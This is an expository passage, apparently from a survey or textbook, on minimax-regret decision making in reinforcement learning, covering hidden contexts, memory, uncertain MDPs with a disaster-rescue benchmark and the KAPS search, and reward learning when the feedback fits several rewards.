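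Regret grows far more slowly if the contexts are clearly different. Chen and colleagues call a set δ-separated if every pair of contexts has some state and action where the probabilities of the next state differ by at least δ in total. A draw in the card game has δ = 2/3, because the probability of each card differs by 1/3. In a δ-separated set, regret grows with H only as a power of log H, but it also increases with 1/δ⁴ and M³.

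Chen and colleagues prove these upper bounds by constructing another policy, without working out what the trained policy does. The constructed policy tests for differences between contexts, and they show that its regret is at most some amount C in every context. The trained policy has the best average value, so its average regret is also at most C. Its regret in any one of the M equally likely contexts is therefore at most MC, by the same conversion as before with d = 1/M.

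For continuous properties such as friction, the chance that training includes the exact real context is zero. The bound then depends on how often training includes contexts close to the real one, and on how similar the policy's value in those contexts is to its value in the real one. If 1% of training contexts are close enough, the factor M becomes 100.

### Finding one context among many

Separation lets an agent tell any two contexts apart, but the agent may have hundreds to consider. Mutti and Tamar (2024), in *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that knows every possible task in advance and then faces one of them for many episodes. They measure its total regret over all the episodes.

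In a method adapted from Chen and colleagues, the agent picks two candidate tasks, visits the state and action where they differ most, and eliminates the one that fits the results less well. It repeats this until one candidate remains, then follows the best policy for that task. The upper bound on its regret grows with M² and with the logarithm of the number of episodes.

Mutti and Tamar prove that under separation alone, regret must grow at least in proportion to M, even though the agent knows every task perfectly. Each task might differ from the others in a different place, so the agent may have to rule them out one at a time. They then propose three kinds of structure that make the search faster. The table compares the main factor in each upper bound for 100 tasks:

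| Structure | Main factor | Value for 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separation only | Number of tasks squared | 10,000 |
| Ten clusters of ten | Clusters squared plus cluster size squared | 200 |
| Each test rules out half the tasks | Number of tests | 7 |
| One policy reveals the task | Number of revealing policies | 1 |

These figures leave out constants, logarithms and the degree of separation, so the comparison is only rough. A film recommendation system could use clusters by finding out which genre a viewer likes before suggesting particular films. A robot exploring unknown terrain in the dark might turn on a torch as its revealing policy.

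Starting a new episode also limits the harm from traps. If the agent returned to the fork at the start of each episode, a wrong first choice would trap it for only that episode, and it would choose correctly in all the others.

### Learning what the contexts are

So far, the agent has known what each context is like. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that must also learn this. In a latent MDP, each episode takes place in one of M MDPs, chosen at random at the start, and the agent does not see which one. The agent aims to maximize its average reward over all M MDPs.

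In the worst case, the number of episodes it needs to come within ε of the best average is at least of the order

(SA/M)^M / ε²,

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. If SA/M stays at 10, going from three contexts to six multiplies this by 1,000. The hard case works like a combination lock. Only one sequence of M actions earns the reward, and only in one context, while wrong sequences give no hint about the right one. This is a limit on training. An agent that already knew the combination would not need to search for it.

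The exponential growth disappears if the agent is told at the end of each episode which context it was in. It can then sort its records by context and estimate each set of probabilities separately. Kwon and colleagues give an algorithm whose total shortfall grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so its average shortfall per episode approaches zero. This result does not require the contexts to be separated.

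If nobody reveals the context, the agent has to infer it from each episode. Kwon and colleagues prove that their algorithm still works if every pair of contexts differs noticeably at every state and action. This condition is much stronger than the one in Chen and colleagues' theorem, which requires a difference at only one state and action. It allows episodes to be short, because every action helps identify the context and the agent does not have to reach a particular state first. The algorithm also needs a fairly accurate initial model of each context, and obtaining one requires further assumptions.

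In their simulations, which had seven contexts, 15 states and three actions, the algorithm found the best policy when it learned the true context after each episode. Without this information, it did equally well if it started with a good model, but settled on a worse policy if it started with a poor one.

### What memory adds

In an ordinary MDP, the best action depends only on the current state and the time remaining, so the agent doesn't need to remember its history. When the context is hidden, the history contains evidence about it. Chen and colleagues conclude that domain randomisation needs memory as well as varied training, because a policy without memory cannot identify the context and its worst-case regret can grow in proportion to H.

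The card game shows how little memory may be enough. A player who follows a fixed rule based only on the latest card can't guarantee more than a 2/3 chance of winning, however many cards it draws. One who instead tracks the lead and stops when it reaches seven guesses wrong with probability 1/129, less than 1%, and has to remember only 13 values, from six behind to six ahead.

Kwon and colleagues note that if rewards are never negative, the best memoryless policy earns at least 1/M of the average reward of the best history-dependent policy. The agent can achieve this by picking the context with the highest attainable reward and always following the best policy for that context. This guarantee is weak when there are many contexts, and it does not limit regret in the others. If memory is impractical, a designer may do better with a small set of memoryless plans to choose from.

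*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses worst-case regret to distinguish contexts that require memory, or some other information about the context, from those that do not. After rescaling rewards to make regrets comparable, it calls contexts overlapping if there are memoryless policies with worst-case regret arbitrarily close to zero. Contexts are non-overlapping if there is a fixed positive amount of regret that every memoryless policy meets or exceeds in at least one context.

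Small changes in weight or friction often produce overlapping contexts, because one careful way of moving works for all of them. Reversed controls usually produce non-overlapping ones. Benad and colleagues give the example of a laptop whose trackpad scrolls the opposite way from what its user expects. No fixed response is right for both directions, and averaging the two would not move the page. But the user can find the direction with a single swipe, which takes almost no effort.

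Whether contexts overlap does not settle how much regret is unavoidable for an agent with memory:

| Contexts | Worst regret without memory | Worst regret with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes that one policy can handle | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| Card game with free draws | 1/3 | As close to 0 as the player likes |
| Heaven and Hell | 1/2 of the reward | 1/2 of the reward |

Benad and colleagues also tested how well agents learn to use such evidence. Their agent summarises its recent experience and uses the summary to adjust the neural network that chooses its actions. On contexts not seen in training, it scored 58.1% higher on average than a memoryless policy trained with domain randomisation, and 11.5% higher than an agent given the true context as an extra input. An agent with the right information therefore does not necessarily learn to use it well. The results do not directly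 measure worst-case regret, because the scores are average rewards and Benad and colleagues classified the test environments partly by how memoryless policies performed in them.

An agent can sometimes act well without identifying the exact context. *Observations Meet Actions* (Gu, Cao et al., 2025) distinguishes the information needed to identify the context from the information needed to act well in it. If card 1 makes up either 60% or 70% of a deck, the player should guess card 1 in both cases, so learning which percentage is correct doesn't help. A condition that requires every pair of contexts to be separated can therefore be stricter than necessary.

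Doctors face a similar problem when patients respond differently to the same drug. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, treat each prostate cancer patient as a hidden context and let the policy use the whole history of blood tests and treatments. In a simulator fitted to clinical data, their policy kept the disease from progressing for 50 months on average, compared with 30 months under an existing rule that pauses and resumes treatment at fixed thresholds. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from memory, because the learned policy could also use different thresholds. Xie and colleagues then trained a version to maximise its worst-case value when patients differ from those in the model, and it did almost as well as the original on patients who matched the model. The doctor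 cannot safely experiment for long, because continuous treatment kills the drug-sensitive cells that hold back the resistant ones, which eventually take over the tumour.

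## Planning a rescue when the layout is unknown

A rescue team may have to settle its whole plan before it knows the layout of the disaster area. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) describe such a team in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*. The team prepares for several possible layouts, each with obstacles and difficult ground in different places. Preparing a separate plan for every layout may be impractical, because responders have to practise each plan and officials may have to approve it.

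### One plan for twelve maps

In the Disaster Rescue benchmark, the team crosses a grid from one corner to the opposite corner. One obstacle is somewhere in the squares marked A, another is in those marked B, and a swamp is in those marked W.

| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | · | W | W | W | Goal |
| 2 | A | A | A | · | W | W | W | · |
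| 3 | A | A | A | · | · | · | B | B |
| 4 | Start | · | · | · | · | · | B | B |

This allows 9 × 4 × 6 = 216 layouts, of which the benchmark uses 12. At each step the team picks one of eight compass directions. It moves in that direction with probability 0.8 and in each of the two neighbouring directions with probability 0.1. A step normally carries a penalty of 0.5, but entering the swamp carries a penalty between 1 and 2. If the team tries to enter an obstacle, it succeeds only 5% of the time and otherwise stays where it is.

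Every route crosses column 7, where each of the four squares could be a swamp or an obstacle. On any given map at least two of them are clear, so a team with the map can aim for a clear square, but a team without it has to risk choosing a swamp or an obstacle.

An uncertain Markov decision process is a finite set of MDPs that share the same states and actions but may differ in their transition probabilities, rewards and starting states. Here each map is one MDP, and therefore one context. The multi-environment MDP in the card game was similar, but the player there could use everything it had seen. Lutz and colleagues consider only deterministic, memoryless plans, which assign one direction to each square. There are still 8³¹ such plans (about 10²⁸).

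A memoryless plan can't respond to a failed step. If it sends the team straight at an obstacle with clear squares on both sides, each attempt has only a 24% chance of moving the team at all, so the team spends about four steps there instead of one. A policy with memory could turn aside after the first failure. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, note that the best policy for such problems may need both memory and random choices.

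Lutz and colleagues rule out memory because a plan with memory could identify the map and then behave differently on each one, so a single plan could contain many. They rule out random choices mainly to make an exact search possible.

### When one plan is optimal on every map

Since regret is never negative, the minimax regret is zero exactly when some policy is optimal in every model.

It is not enough for every pair of models to share an optimal policy. Suppose there are three routes, x, y and z, and a flood has closed exactly one of them. The team earns 1 if it takes an open route and 0 otherwise.

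| Context | Open routes | Regret of x | Regret of y | Regret of z | Regret of an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x, y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | y, z | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x, z | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

Any two contexts have an open route in common, but no route is open in all three. If the team always takes the same route, its worst-case regret is 1. Choosing each route with probability 1/3 lowers this to 1/3. No mixture can do better, because each route fails in exactly one context, so a mixture's regrets in the three contexts add up to 1 and at least one of them must be 1/3 or more.

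### Why the best plan is hard to find

Lutz and colleagues prove that finding the best single plan is NP-hard, so a fast method for finding that plan would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Nobody knows of such a method, and most experts doubt that one exists.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. It asks whether one can make each of several variables true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A clause gives three conditions, at least one of which must be met. For example:

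1. a is true, or b is true, or c is true.
2. a is false, or b is false, or d is true.

We can turn this into a planning problem with a row of rooms, one for each variable, which an agent visits in order. In each room, the agent sets that variable to true or false. Each clause has its own model, in which the agent earns 1 and stops as soon as one of its choices satisfies the clause. If it leaves the last room without satisfying the clause, it earns nothing.

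Suppose the plan is to choose "true" in room a and "false" in room b. In model 1 the agent succeeds in room a. In model 2 the first choice doesn't help, but the agent succeeds in room b. Its choices in rooms c and d no longer matter.

A deterministic, memoryless plan makes the same choice in a given room whatever the model, so its choices assign one truth value to each variable. An agent that knew the clause could always earn 1, so the plan has zero regret in every model exactly when its truth values satisfy every clause. With m clauses and n variables, there are only m models with n + 2 states each, so converting a 3-SAT problem into this form is quick. A fast method for finding minimax-regret plans would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

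The same construction shows that checking larger groups of models may not help. Three variables a, b and c give eight possible clauses, each of which names a truth value for every variable and is satisfied if at least one variable has the value named. Each assignment of truth values breaks exactly one clause, and different assignments break different clauses. Any seven of the eight models therefore share an optimal plan, but no plan is optimal in all eight.

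The theorem covers deterministic, memoryless policies. In the rooms problem, such a policy has a worst-case regret of 0 or 1. Tossing a coin in each room guarantees a regret of at most 1/8 if each clause mentions three different variables. But randomising doesn't make it easier to tell whether zero regret is possible. A randomised policy that never fails must succeed however its coins land, so fixing the tosses in advance would give a deterministic policy that never fails.

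The proof leaves out discounting, which makes later rewards worth less, although Lutz and colleagues include it in their definition of value. With discounting, success in room b would be worth slightly less than success in room a, so a plan that satisfied every clause could still have some regret. Increasing the reward in later rooms by just enough to cancel the discount fixes the proof.

Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, proved that minimising the largest regret is NP-hard even when only the rewards are unknown. Averaging over the contexts instead is also hard when their transition probabilities differ. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, notes that maximising even the equal-weight average of two such models is NP-hard. This also limits methods that search for the least favourable prior, since they have to find the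 best policy for a series of weighted averages.

NP-hardness concerns the hardest instances, however, and a particular rescue problem may still be easy to solve.

### Three ways to search

In *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2013) sample complete maps and write the problem as an integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program minimises a number r that must be at least as large as the plan's regret on each sampled map.

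The difficulty is that a square's value depends on the probability of each action there multiplied by the value of taking it, and both are unknown. If the plan is deterministic, each probability is 0 or 1, so it can act as a switch that turns the constraints for that action on or off. For randomised plans, Ahmed and colleagues rewrite the product of a probability p and a value v as

pv = ((v + p)/2)² − ((v − p)/2)²

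and approximate each square by a series of straight lines. More lines give a closer approximation but make the program larger.

The time this takes grows very quickly. In tests reported in *Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2017), the deterministic program took 0.1 seconds on a grid of 9 squares, 27 seconds on 12 and 48 minutes on 16. From 24 squares upwards it reached the one-hour limit. Randomised plans had a lower worst regret at every grid size. On 9 squares, where both programs finished in under a minute, it was 1.85, against 2.27 for deterministic plans.

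Rigter and colleagues use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the goal. They first find the lowest possible remaining cost from every square on every map. They then split a plan's regret into the loss from each move:

loss from a move = cost of the move + lowest remaining cost afterwards − lowest remaining cost before.

Suppose the swamp is in row 2, column 7, and costs 1.5 to enter, and that there are no slips or discounting. A plan follows row 4 to column 5 and then goes diagonally through the swamp to the goal, for a total cost of 4.5. A team with the map would leave row 4 one square earlier and pass through row 1, column 7, for a total cost of 3.5. The plan's regret of 1 comes from two moves. Staying in row 4 for one square too long adds 0.5, because every route that reaches the goal in the fewest steps then crosses the swamp. Entering the swamp instead of taking an extra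 step around it adds another 0.5.

With the regret in this form, the planner can choose an action for each square by minimising the worst loss from then on. This finds the minimax-regret plan exactly if the uncertainties are independent, meaning that fixing what happens after one action in one square leaves all the possibilities open everywhere else. Disaster Rescue doesn't meet this condition, because there is only one swamp. A calculation that treats each square separately could place the swamp in all three W squares that a team crosses, and so count its effect three times. This overstates the regret and can make the plan too cautious.

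Rigter and colleagues reduce this error by keeping the map fixed for n steps at a time. Multiplying n by a whole number never raises the best upper bound on the worst regret, and doing so improved the plans considerably in their experiments. But the number of squares the team might reach in n steps can grow exponentially with n, and so can the size of each calculation.

A quicker method from Ahmed and colleagues adds up myopic regret, the amount by which each move's penalty exceeds the smallest penalty available at that moment. The total can be a very poor measure of a plan in Disaster Rescue. A team that walked in circles on clear ground would have no myopic regret, because no single step there could have a smaller penalty.

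The third approach, which Lutz and colleagues call KAPS, is an exact search that rules out large groups of plans at once. It starts with every plan, then repeatedly picks a square and a direction and splits the remaining plans into two branches, those that go in that direction from that square and those that don't.

For each branch, KAPS finds the branch's best plan for each map separately and compares it with the best plan for that map when nothing is ruled out. The largest shortfall on any map is a lower bound on the worst regret of every plan in the branch. If this bound is no lower than the worst regret of the best plan found so far, KAPS discards the branch.

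In the three-route example, the bound is zero before any split, because each context can have its own open route. If the plan must take x, the bound rises to 1 because of context 2. If the plan may not take x, the bound stays at zero, since y is open in contexts 1 and 2 and z is open in context 3. KAPS then splits these remaining plans into those that take y and those that take z, and both bounds rise to 1. Every branch now has a bound of 1, so no fixed route has a worst regret below 1.

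Finding a good plan early lets KAPS discard more branches, so it first averages the transition probabilities and rewards of all the maps and finds the best plan for the averaged map. It then splits first on the squares that this plan visits most.

### How the methods compare

Lutz and colleagues gave each method five minutes per problem. They also tested two simple approaches. One uses the best plan for the averaged map, and the other finds the best plan for each map and keeps whichever has the lowest worst regret. The table shows the worst regret on two versions of Disaster Rescue:

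| Method | 32 squares, 12 maps | 100 squares, 20 maps |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan for the averaged map | 0.58 | 3.33 |
| Best of the plans for single maps | 0.49 | 1.58 |
| Myopic regret, three steps at a time | 0.87 | 3.56 |
| Dynamic programming, three steps at a time | 0.57 | 1.18 |
| Integer program | 0.56 | 9.28 |
| KAPS | 0.34 | 1.06 |

On the smaller version, KAPS took about a second to find its plan and prove it optimal. The plan's worst-case regret is 0.34, less than the cost of one ordinary step. The integer program had reached only 0.56 after five minutes, which the best single-map plan beat in under a second.

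On the larger version, KAPS ran out of time before proving its plan optimal. Its lower bound was 14.2% below the regret of its best plan, so the minimum regret lies between about 0.91 and 1.06.

The averaged map does poorly partly because it misrepresents obstacles. If a square is blocked on one map in nine, a failed attempt to enter it on the averaged map happens by chance and the next attempt will probably succeed, whereas on a real map the next attempt will probably fail too. The best plan for the averaged map therefore differs from the average-case policy for the real maps.

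KAPS and the integer program tied for the lowest worst regret on eight of the 13 problems. KAPS was clearly ahead on three, which were both versions of Disaster Rescue and a taxi problem where its worst regret was 12.5 compared with 21.3. The integer program did better on the other two, but by only 0.01. The larger difference was in proving that a plan was the best possible, which KAPS did on nine problems and the integer program on three.

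The comparison is less informative about Rigter and colleagues' original method, because Lutz and colleagues used a version whose plans depend only on the current square. In the original, a plan could also depend on the number of steps since it last fixed the map. Rigter and colleagues found that with larger n their method beat the integer program's best memoryless plan, and they credited this limited memory. KAPS may therefore find a better memoryless plan without finding a better policy overall.

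These guarantees cover only the maps on the list. Adding more of the 216 layouts to the smaller problem could raise the minimum above 0.34. A well-chosen sample can still be useful. Ahmed and colleagues picked maps whose best plans differed as much as possible. With 15 maps on a 16-square grid, the worst regret on a test set of 250 maps was within 10% of the worst regret on the sample.

### Preparing more than one plan

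If the team will learn the map before it sets out, it can prepare k plans and then use the most suitable one. The objective becomes

min over sets of k plans of max over maps of min over plans in the set of regret.

When k = 1, this is the original problem. If there are as many plans as maps, the regret is zero, because each map can have its own best plan. For k in between, the regret is zero exactly when the maps can be divided into at most k groups, each with a plan that is optimal on all its maps.

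In the three-route example, adding a second plan lowers the worst regret from 1 to 0, because route x works in contexts 1 and 3 and route y works in context 2.

To find the best set of plans, KAPS searches over ways of grouping the maps and over plans for each group. Twelve maps can form two groups in 2,047 ways and three groups in 86,526. Adding a map to a group can never lower the group's minimax regret, so KAPS can discard every grouping that puts two badly conflicting maps together. It therefore places the most conflicting maps first. However, comparing pairs can miss a conflict. In the three-route example, every pair has zero minimax regret, and the conflict appears only when KAPS searches for one plan for all three contexts.

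Lutz and colleagues tested sets of plans on the smallest version of each of their six benchmarks. Adding a second plan removed all regret in two of them. One was Frozen Lake, in which an agent crosses slippery ice with holes in unknown places, and the other involved switching a device between sleep, idle and active modes. In all six benchmarks, the second plan reduced regret more than any later one. The search also remained practical on larger problems. For a machine-maintenance benchmark with two plans, KAPS found the optimum and proved it was optimal within about 100 seconds in every test, including those with 501 states or 100 models.

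These results depend on how the benchmarks' models fall into groups. If only one of the three routes were open in each context, the worst regret would stay at 1 until the team prepared a third plan.

Two plans are also of little use if the team has to choose between them blindly. If it prepared only x and y in the original example and tossed a coin, its worst regret would be 1/2, compared with 1/3 for an even mixture of all three routes. But the team only needs to know whether x is open, not the whole map. If x is blocked, it can take y.

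The information doesn't have to be perfect either. If scouts report on route x and are wrong 10% of the time, following their report gives a worst regret of 0.1. Preparing two plans and using the scouts is better than mixing all three routes if the scouts are wrong less than a third of the time.

If the map arrives after the team has set out, the team may still be able to switch plans, because each plan gives a direction for every square. But the new plan may be poor from the team's current square. The search scores plans only by their value from the start, so the directions for squares that a plan rarely visits have little effect on its score. A designer who expects late information would need to account for switching in the objective.

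Whether this approach is suitable therefore depends on when people learn the context. In one of Rigter and colleagues' tests, an underwater glider must cross part of the Norwegian Sea at an unknown time between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., and the 12 models are hourly forecasts of the currents. The operator will know the time at launch, so a few prepared plans could work well. In their medical test, the models represent different ways a patient might respond to three treatments. A doctor may not learn which model applies until after choosing the first treatment.

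## Learning a reward from feedback that fits several rewards

To compare rescue plans, someone has to decide how bad it is to enter a swamp. People find it hard to put a number on this, so designers often have an agent infer the reward from feedback, such as demonstrations or comparisons between two outcomes. Usually more than one reward fits the feedback. These rewards form the feasible reward set, and each one is a context. The agent normally doesn't observe rewards while it acts, so unlike the card player, it can't identify the context by acting and needs more feedback. An agent can also pursue the wrong goal after training on the true reward, but that is a different problem.

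### Two rewards that explain the same choices

Suppose a driver always takes a fast, quiet motorway instead of a slow, busy village road. A speed reward, which gives 1 for a fast road, could explain this choice. A mixed reward, which gives 3 for a fast road and 4 for a quiet one, could also explain it.

| Road | Speed reward | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway (fast, quiet) | 1 | 7 |
| Village road (slow, busy) | 0 | 0 |
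| Main street (fast, busy) | 1 | 3 |
| Ring road (slow, quiet) | 0 | 4 |

Both rewards explain the driver's choice, and watching a thousand more trips on the same two roads would not rule out either. In a new town, the agent must choose between the main street and the ring road. The main street is better by 1 under the speed reward, and the ring road is better by 1 under the mixed reward.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats each piece of feedback as a constraint on the reward. If a demonstrator acts optimally, the feasible rewards are those under which no policy earns more than the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator may fall short of optimal by up to t, more rewards are feasible. If a person prefers one sequence of events to another, the preferred sequence must have at least as much total reward. A feasible reward has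 to satisfy all the constraints, so extra feedback can shrink the set but never enlarge it. Even poor demonstrations can help, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) studies what several demonstrators can reveal when none is optimal.

An agent that knows exactly how often the demonstrator takes each action still cannot tell some rewards apart. Suppose we add 5 to the reward for pushing a door to enter a room and subtract 5 from the reward for leaving the room. If everyone starts and finishes outside the room, the two changes cancel, so the demonstrator behaves as before. But if someone later locks the door, an agent with the altered reward can keep pushing it and collect 5 each time. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes such changes for demonstrators who choose better actions more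 often but not always. Kim, Cho and colleagues prove a similar result for language models in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026). They use "regret" to model how people compare answers, and their method does not minimise worst-case regret.

In the original environment, such a change adds the same amount to every policy's value, so regret stays the same. The change matters only if the agent will use the reward in an environment that works differently.

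### Asking questions to reduce regret

*Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) combines planning with questions about the reward. Unlike the rescue team, its agent knows how its actions affect the environment. The agent finds the minimax-regret policy for the feasible rewards, asks a question, and removes the rewards that conflict with the answer. It repeats this until the worst-case regret is acceptably low.

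For example, suppose a household robot has time either to tidy a bedroom or to wash three windows. A tidy bedroom is worth between $0 and $10 to the owner, and each clean window is worth between $1 and $3. Tidying could be better by up to $10 − $3 = $7, and washing by up to $9 − $0 = $9. By the formula for two actions, the robot should tidy with probability 7/16, and its worst regret is 63/16, or about $3.94.

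The robot can ask whether either value is above the middle of its range:

| Question | Worst regret if yes | Worst regret if no |
|---|---|---|
| Is a tidy bedroom worth at least $5? | $2.55 | $1.64 |
| Is a clean window worth at least $2? | $2.77 | $3.23 |

The robot asks the bedroom question first because it guarantees a regret of at most $2.55, compared with $3.23 for the window question. If the owner says yes, washing can be better than tidying by at most $4, so the robot would tidy with probability 7/11.

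The window question is now better because it guarantees a regret of at most $2, while asking whether the bedroom is worth at least $7.50 guarantees a regret of at most $2.12. If the owner says a clean window is worth less than $2, the worst regret falls to about $0.88. A designer who accepts a regret of $1 can then stop asking questions, although the bedroom could still be worth anything from $5 to $10.

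*Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (2003) shows how to efficiently find the best next question for a single decision, where each question asks a person to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. For longer plans, Regan and Boutilier choose questions with a quicker method based on the current solution and the width of each reward's range.

Xu and Mannor showed that finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard. Regan and Boutilier start with a few feasible rewards and find the policy whose maximum regret over those rewards is lowest. They then search for the feasible reward under which that policy has the highest regret, add it to the list, and repeat until no reward gives a higher regret than those already listed.

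This search needs to compare the policy only with policies that are optimal for some feasible reward. There can be thousands of these, so the search uses a partial list and calculates how much this list could understate the best attainable value. In one test, this error fell to less than 1% of its initial size after 500 policies. Each answer from the user also rules out some policies, which makes room for others on the list.

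*Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* uses comparisons because people may find questions about exact values hard to answer. The household robot would know what to do after a single comparison, in which its owner says whether a tidy bedroom is better than three clean windows. When there are many options, delaying questions also helps, because if one option turns out to be better than two others, the agent doesn't need to know how those two compare.

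### Measuring what the feedback leaves unknown

Lazzati and Metelli generalise the worst-case objective to other uses of a learned reward. Let L(r, x) be the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. They choose x to attain

min over x of max over feasible rewards r of L(r, x).

Lazzati and Metelli call this minimum the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use. If x is a policy and L is the best attainable value minus the value of x, the objective is minimax regret. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the same objective over a set of candidate rewards. If the policy must satisfy a constraint, such as a spending limit, Lazzati and Metelli compare it only with policies that also satisfy the constraint.

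Their other uses have different losses. For imitation, the loss is the absolute difference between the policy's value and the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator earns 5 and the policy earns 8, the imitation loss is 3, even though the policy has less regret than the demonstrator. When the goal is to estimate how strongly someone prefers one policy to another, the loss is the error in the estimate.

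In an earlier framework, Joar Skalse and colleagues ask whether all feasible rewards lead to the same choice. Lazzati and Metelli instead measure how much any disagreement matters. In their example, action 1 earns 1 under the first reward and 1 − Δ under the second, while action 2 earns 0 under the first and 1 under the second. If Δ = 0.1, always taking action 1 has a worst regret of 0.1. The best mixture takes action 1 with probability 1/(1 + Δ), about 91%, and has a worst regret of Δ/(1 + Δ), about 0.09. Lazzati and Metelli mistakenly suggest that mixing the actions equally would be better than always taking action 1, but an equal mixture has a worst regret of 0.5.

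Most existing methods select one feasible reward and maximise it, which can miss a good compromise. Suppose the new town has a third road whose value is halfway between those of the main street and the ring road under both rewards. Its regret is 0.5 under either reward, while each of the other roads has a worst-case regret of 1. But the third road is not the best under either reward, and under a weighted average of the two it can at most tie for best. An agent that maximises a single feasible reward would therefore have no reason to prefer it.

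Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, covers only one of these uses, which is estimating how much more a person values one policy than another. It accepts demonstrations that fall short of the optimum by at most a known amount, as well as comparisons between trajectories or policies. It works as follows:

1. Estimate how often each policy visits each state and takes each action. Where there are demonstrations, also explore the environment to learn how it works.
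2. Find the smallest and largest differences in value, m and M, that any feasible reward allows between the two policies.
3. Report the midpoint, (m + M)/2, with a possible error of (M − m)/2.

They prove that, with high probability, Rob-ReL's error exceeds the uninformativeness by at most ε, and its reported worst-case error is accurate to within ε. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of recorded trajectories it needs grows polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps, and in proportion to 1/ε². The proof assumes that some reward satisfies every constraint by a positive margin. This rules out demonstrators assumed to be exactly optimal, because no reward can make a policy better than optimal.

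In a small simulated example, Alice values three kinds of object on a road, and Rob-ReL estimates how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback are consistent with any difference from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL chooses the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback could be wrong by up to twice as much. Lazzati and Metelli gave the algorithm exact information about the policies and the environment, so this uncertainty comes entirely from the limited feedback.

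The interval is enough to find the minimax-regret choice between the two policies, even though the feedback does not show which one Alice prefers. The agent should steer right with probability 1.02/1.64, or 62%. If it had to commit to one policy, it should steer right, because the interval's midpoint is positive.

### When the scale is arbitrary

The household robot's possible rewards are all measured in dollars, but the driver's choices don't put the rewards that fit them on a common scale. If we multiply the mixed reward by ten, it still explains the driver's choice of the motorway, but the ring road's lead over the main street under that reward rises from 1 to 10. The minimax-regret probability of taking the main street therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/11.

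Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, objects that Regan and Boutilier's measure depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying a reward by ten doesn't change which policies are optimal, but it multiplies every regret by ten. If all positive multiples are feasible, a policy that is suboptimal under at least one feasible reward has unlimited worst-case regret.

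There are several ways to fix the scale. After any of them, multiplying the mixed reward by ten no longer affects the choice, but they lead to different choices:

| Measure of regret | Main street's lead under the speed reward | Ring road's lead under the mixed reward | Probability of main street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Mixed reward multiplied by ten | 1 | 10 | 9% |
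| Weights have length 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 83% |
| Rewards run from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 88% |
| Divide by best attainable value | 1 | 0.25 | 80% |
| Divide by best minus worst value | 1 | 1 | 50% |

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) scales the weights so that their squares sum to 1, so the mixed reward's weights of 3 and 4 become 0.6 and 0.8. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* sets the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1. Here the extremes are the village road and the motorway, so we divide the mixed reward by 7. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) similarly divides worst-case regret by the widest range of values that the true reward can produce in any situation.

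Dividing regret by the best attainable value gives relative regret, but this creates a new problem, because adding a constant to a reward changes the relative regret. If we add 96 to the mixed reward for every road, the ring road is worth 100 and the main street 99. The relative regret of taking the main street falls from 0.25 to 0.01, and the agent takes it 99% of the time.

Turner proposes dividing regret by the difference between the best and worst attainable values, which is unaffected by adding a constant to the reward. He calls the result proportional regret. With two options, the better one always has a proportional regret of 0 and the worse one 1, so the agent chooses between them with equal probability whenever the rewards rank them differently. This is reasonable if the rewards' scales have no meaning, but it discards useful information if the rewards are in dollars.

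Proportional regret can also depend on a very bad option that nobody would choose. Suppose we add a flooded road worth 0 under the speed reward and −6 under the mixed reward. The range of values under the mixed reward grows from 1 to 10, so the proportional regret of taking the main street shrinks from 1 to 0.1, and the agent now takes the main street 91% of the time. Ordinary minimax regret would not change, because the flooded road doesn't raise the best attainable value under either reward.

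Turner also shows that if the feasible set is large enough, no policy can guarantee a proportional regret below 1/2 without learning more about the reward. For example, suppose the set contains both a reward and its negative. The best policy under one is the worst under the other, and any policy's proportional regrets under the two add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Learning the true reward from a person later may not help an agent that has to make an irreversible choice first, as at the fork between Heaven and Hell.

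We cannot tell which scale is right from the driver's consistent choices, but we might be able to from occasional mistakes. Under a common model of noisy choice, a driver with the speed reward would take the motorway 73% of the time, and one with the mixed reward 99.9% of the time. This only works if we know how mistakes depend on the reward. A driver with rewards ten times as large who was also ten times as careless would make each choice just as often.

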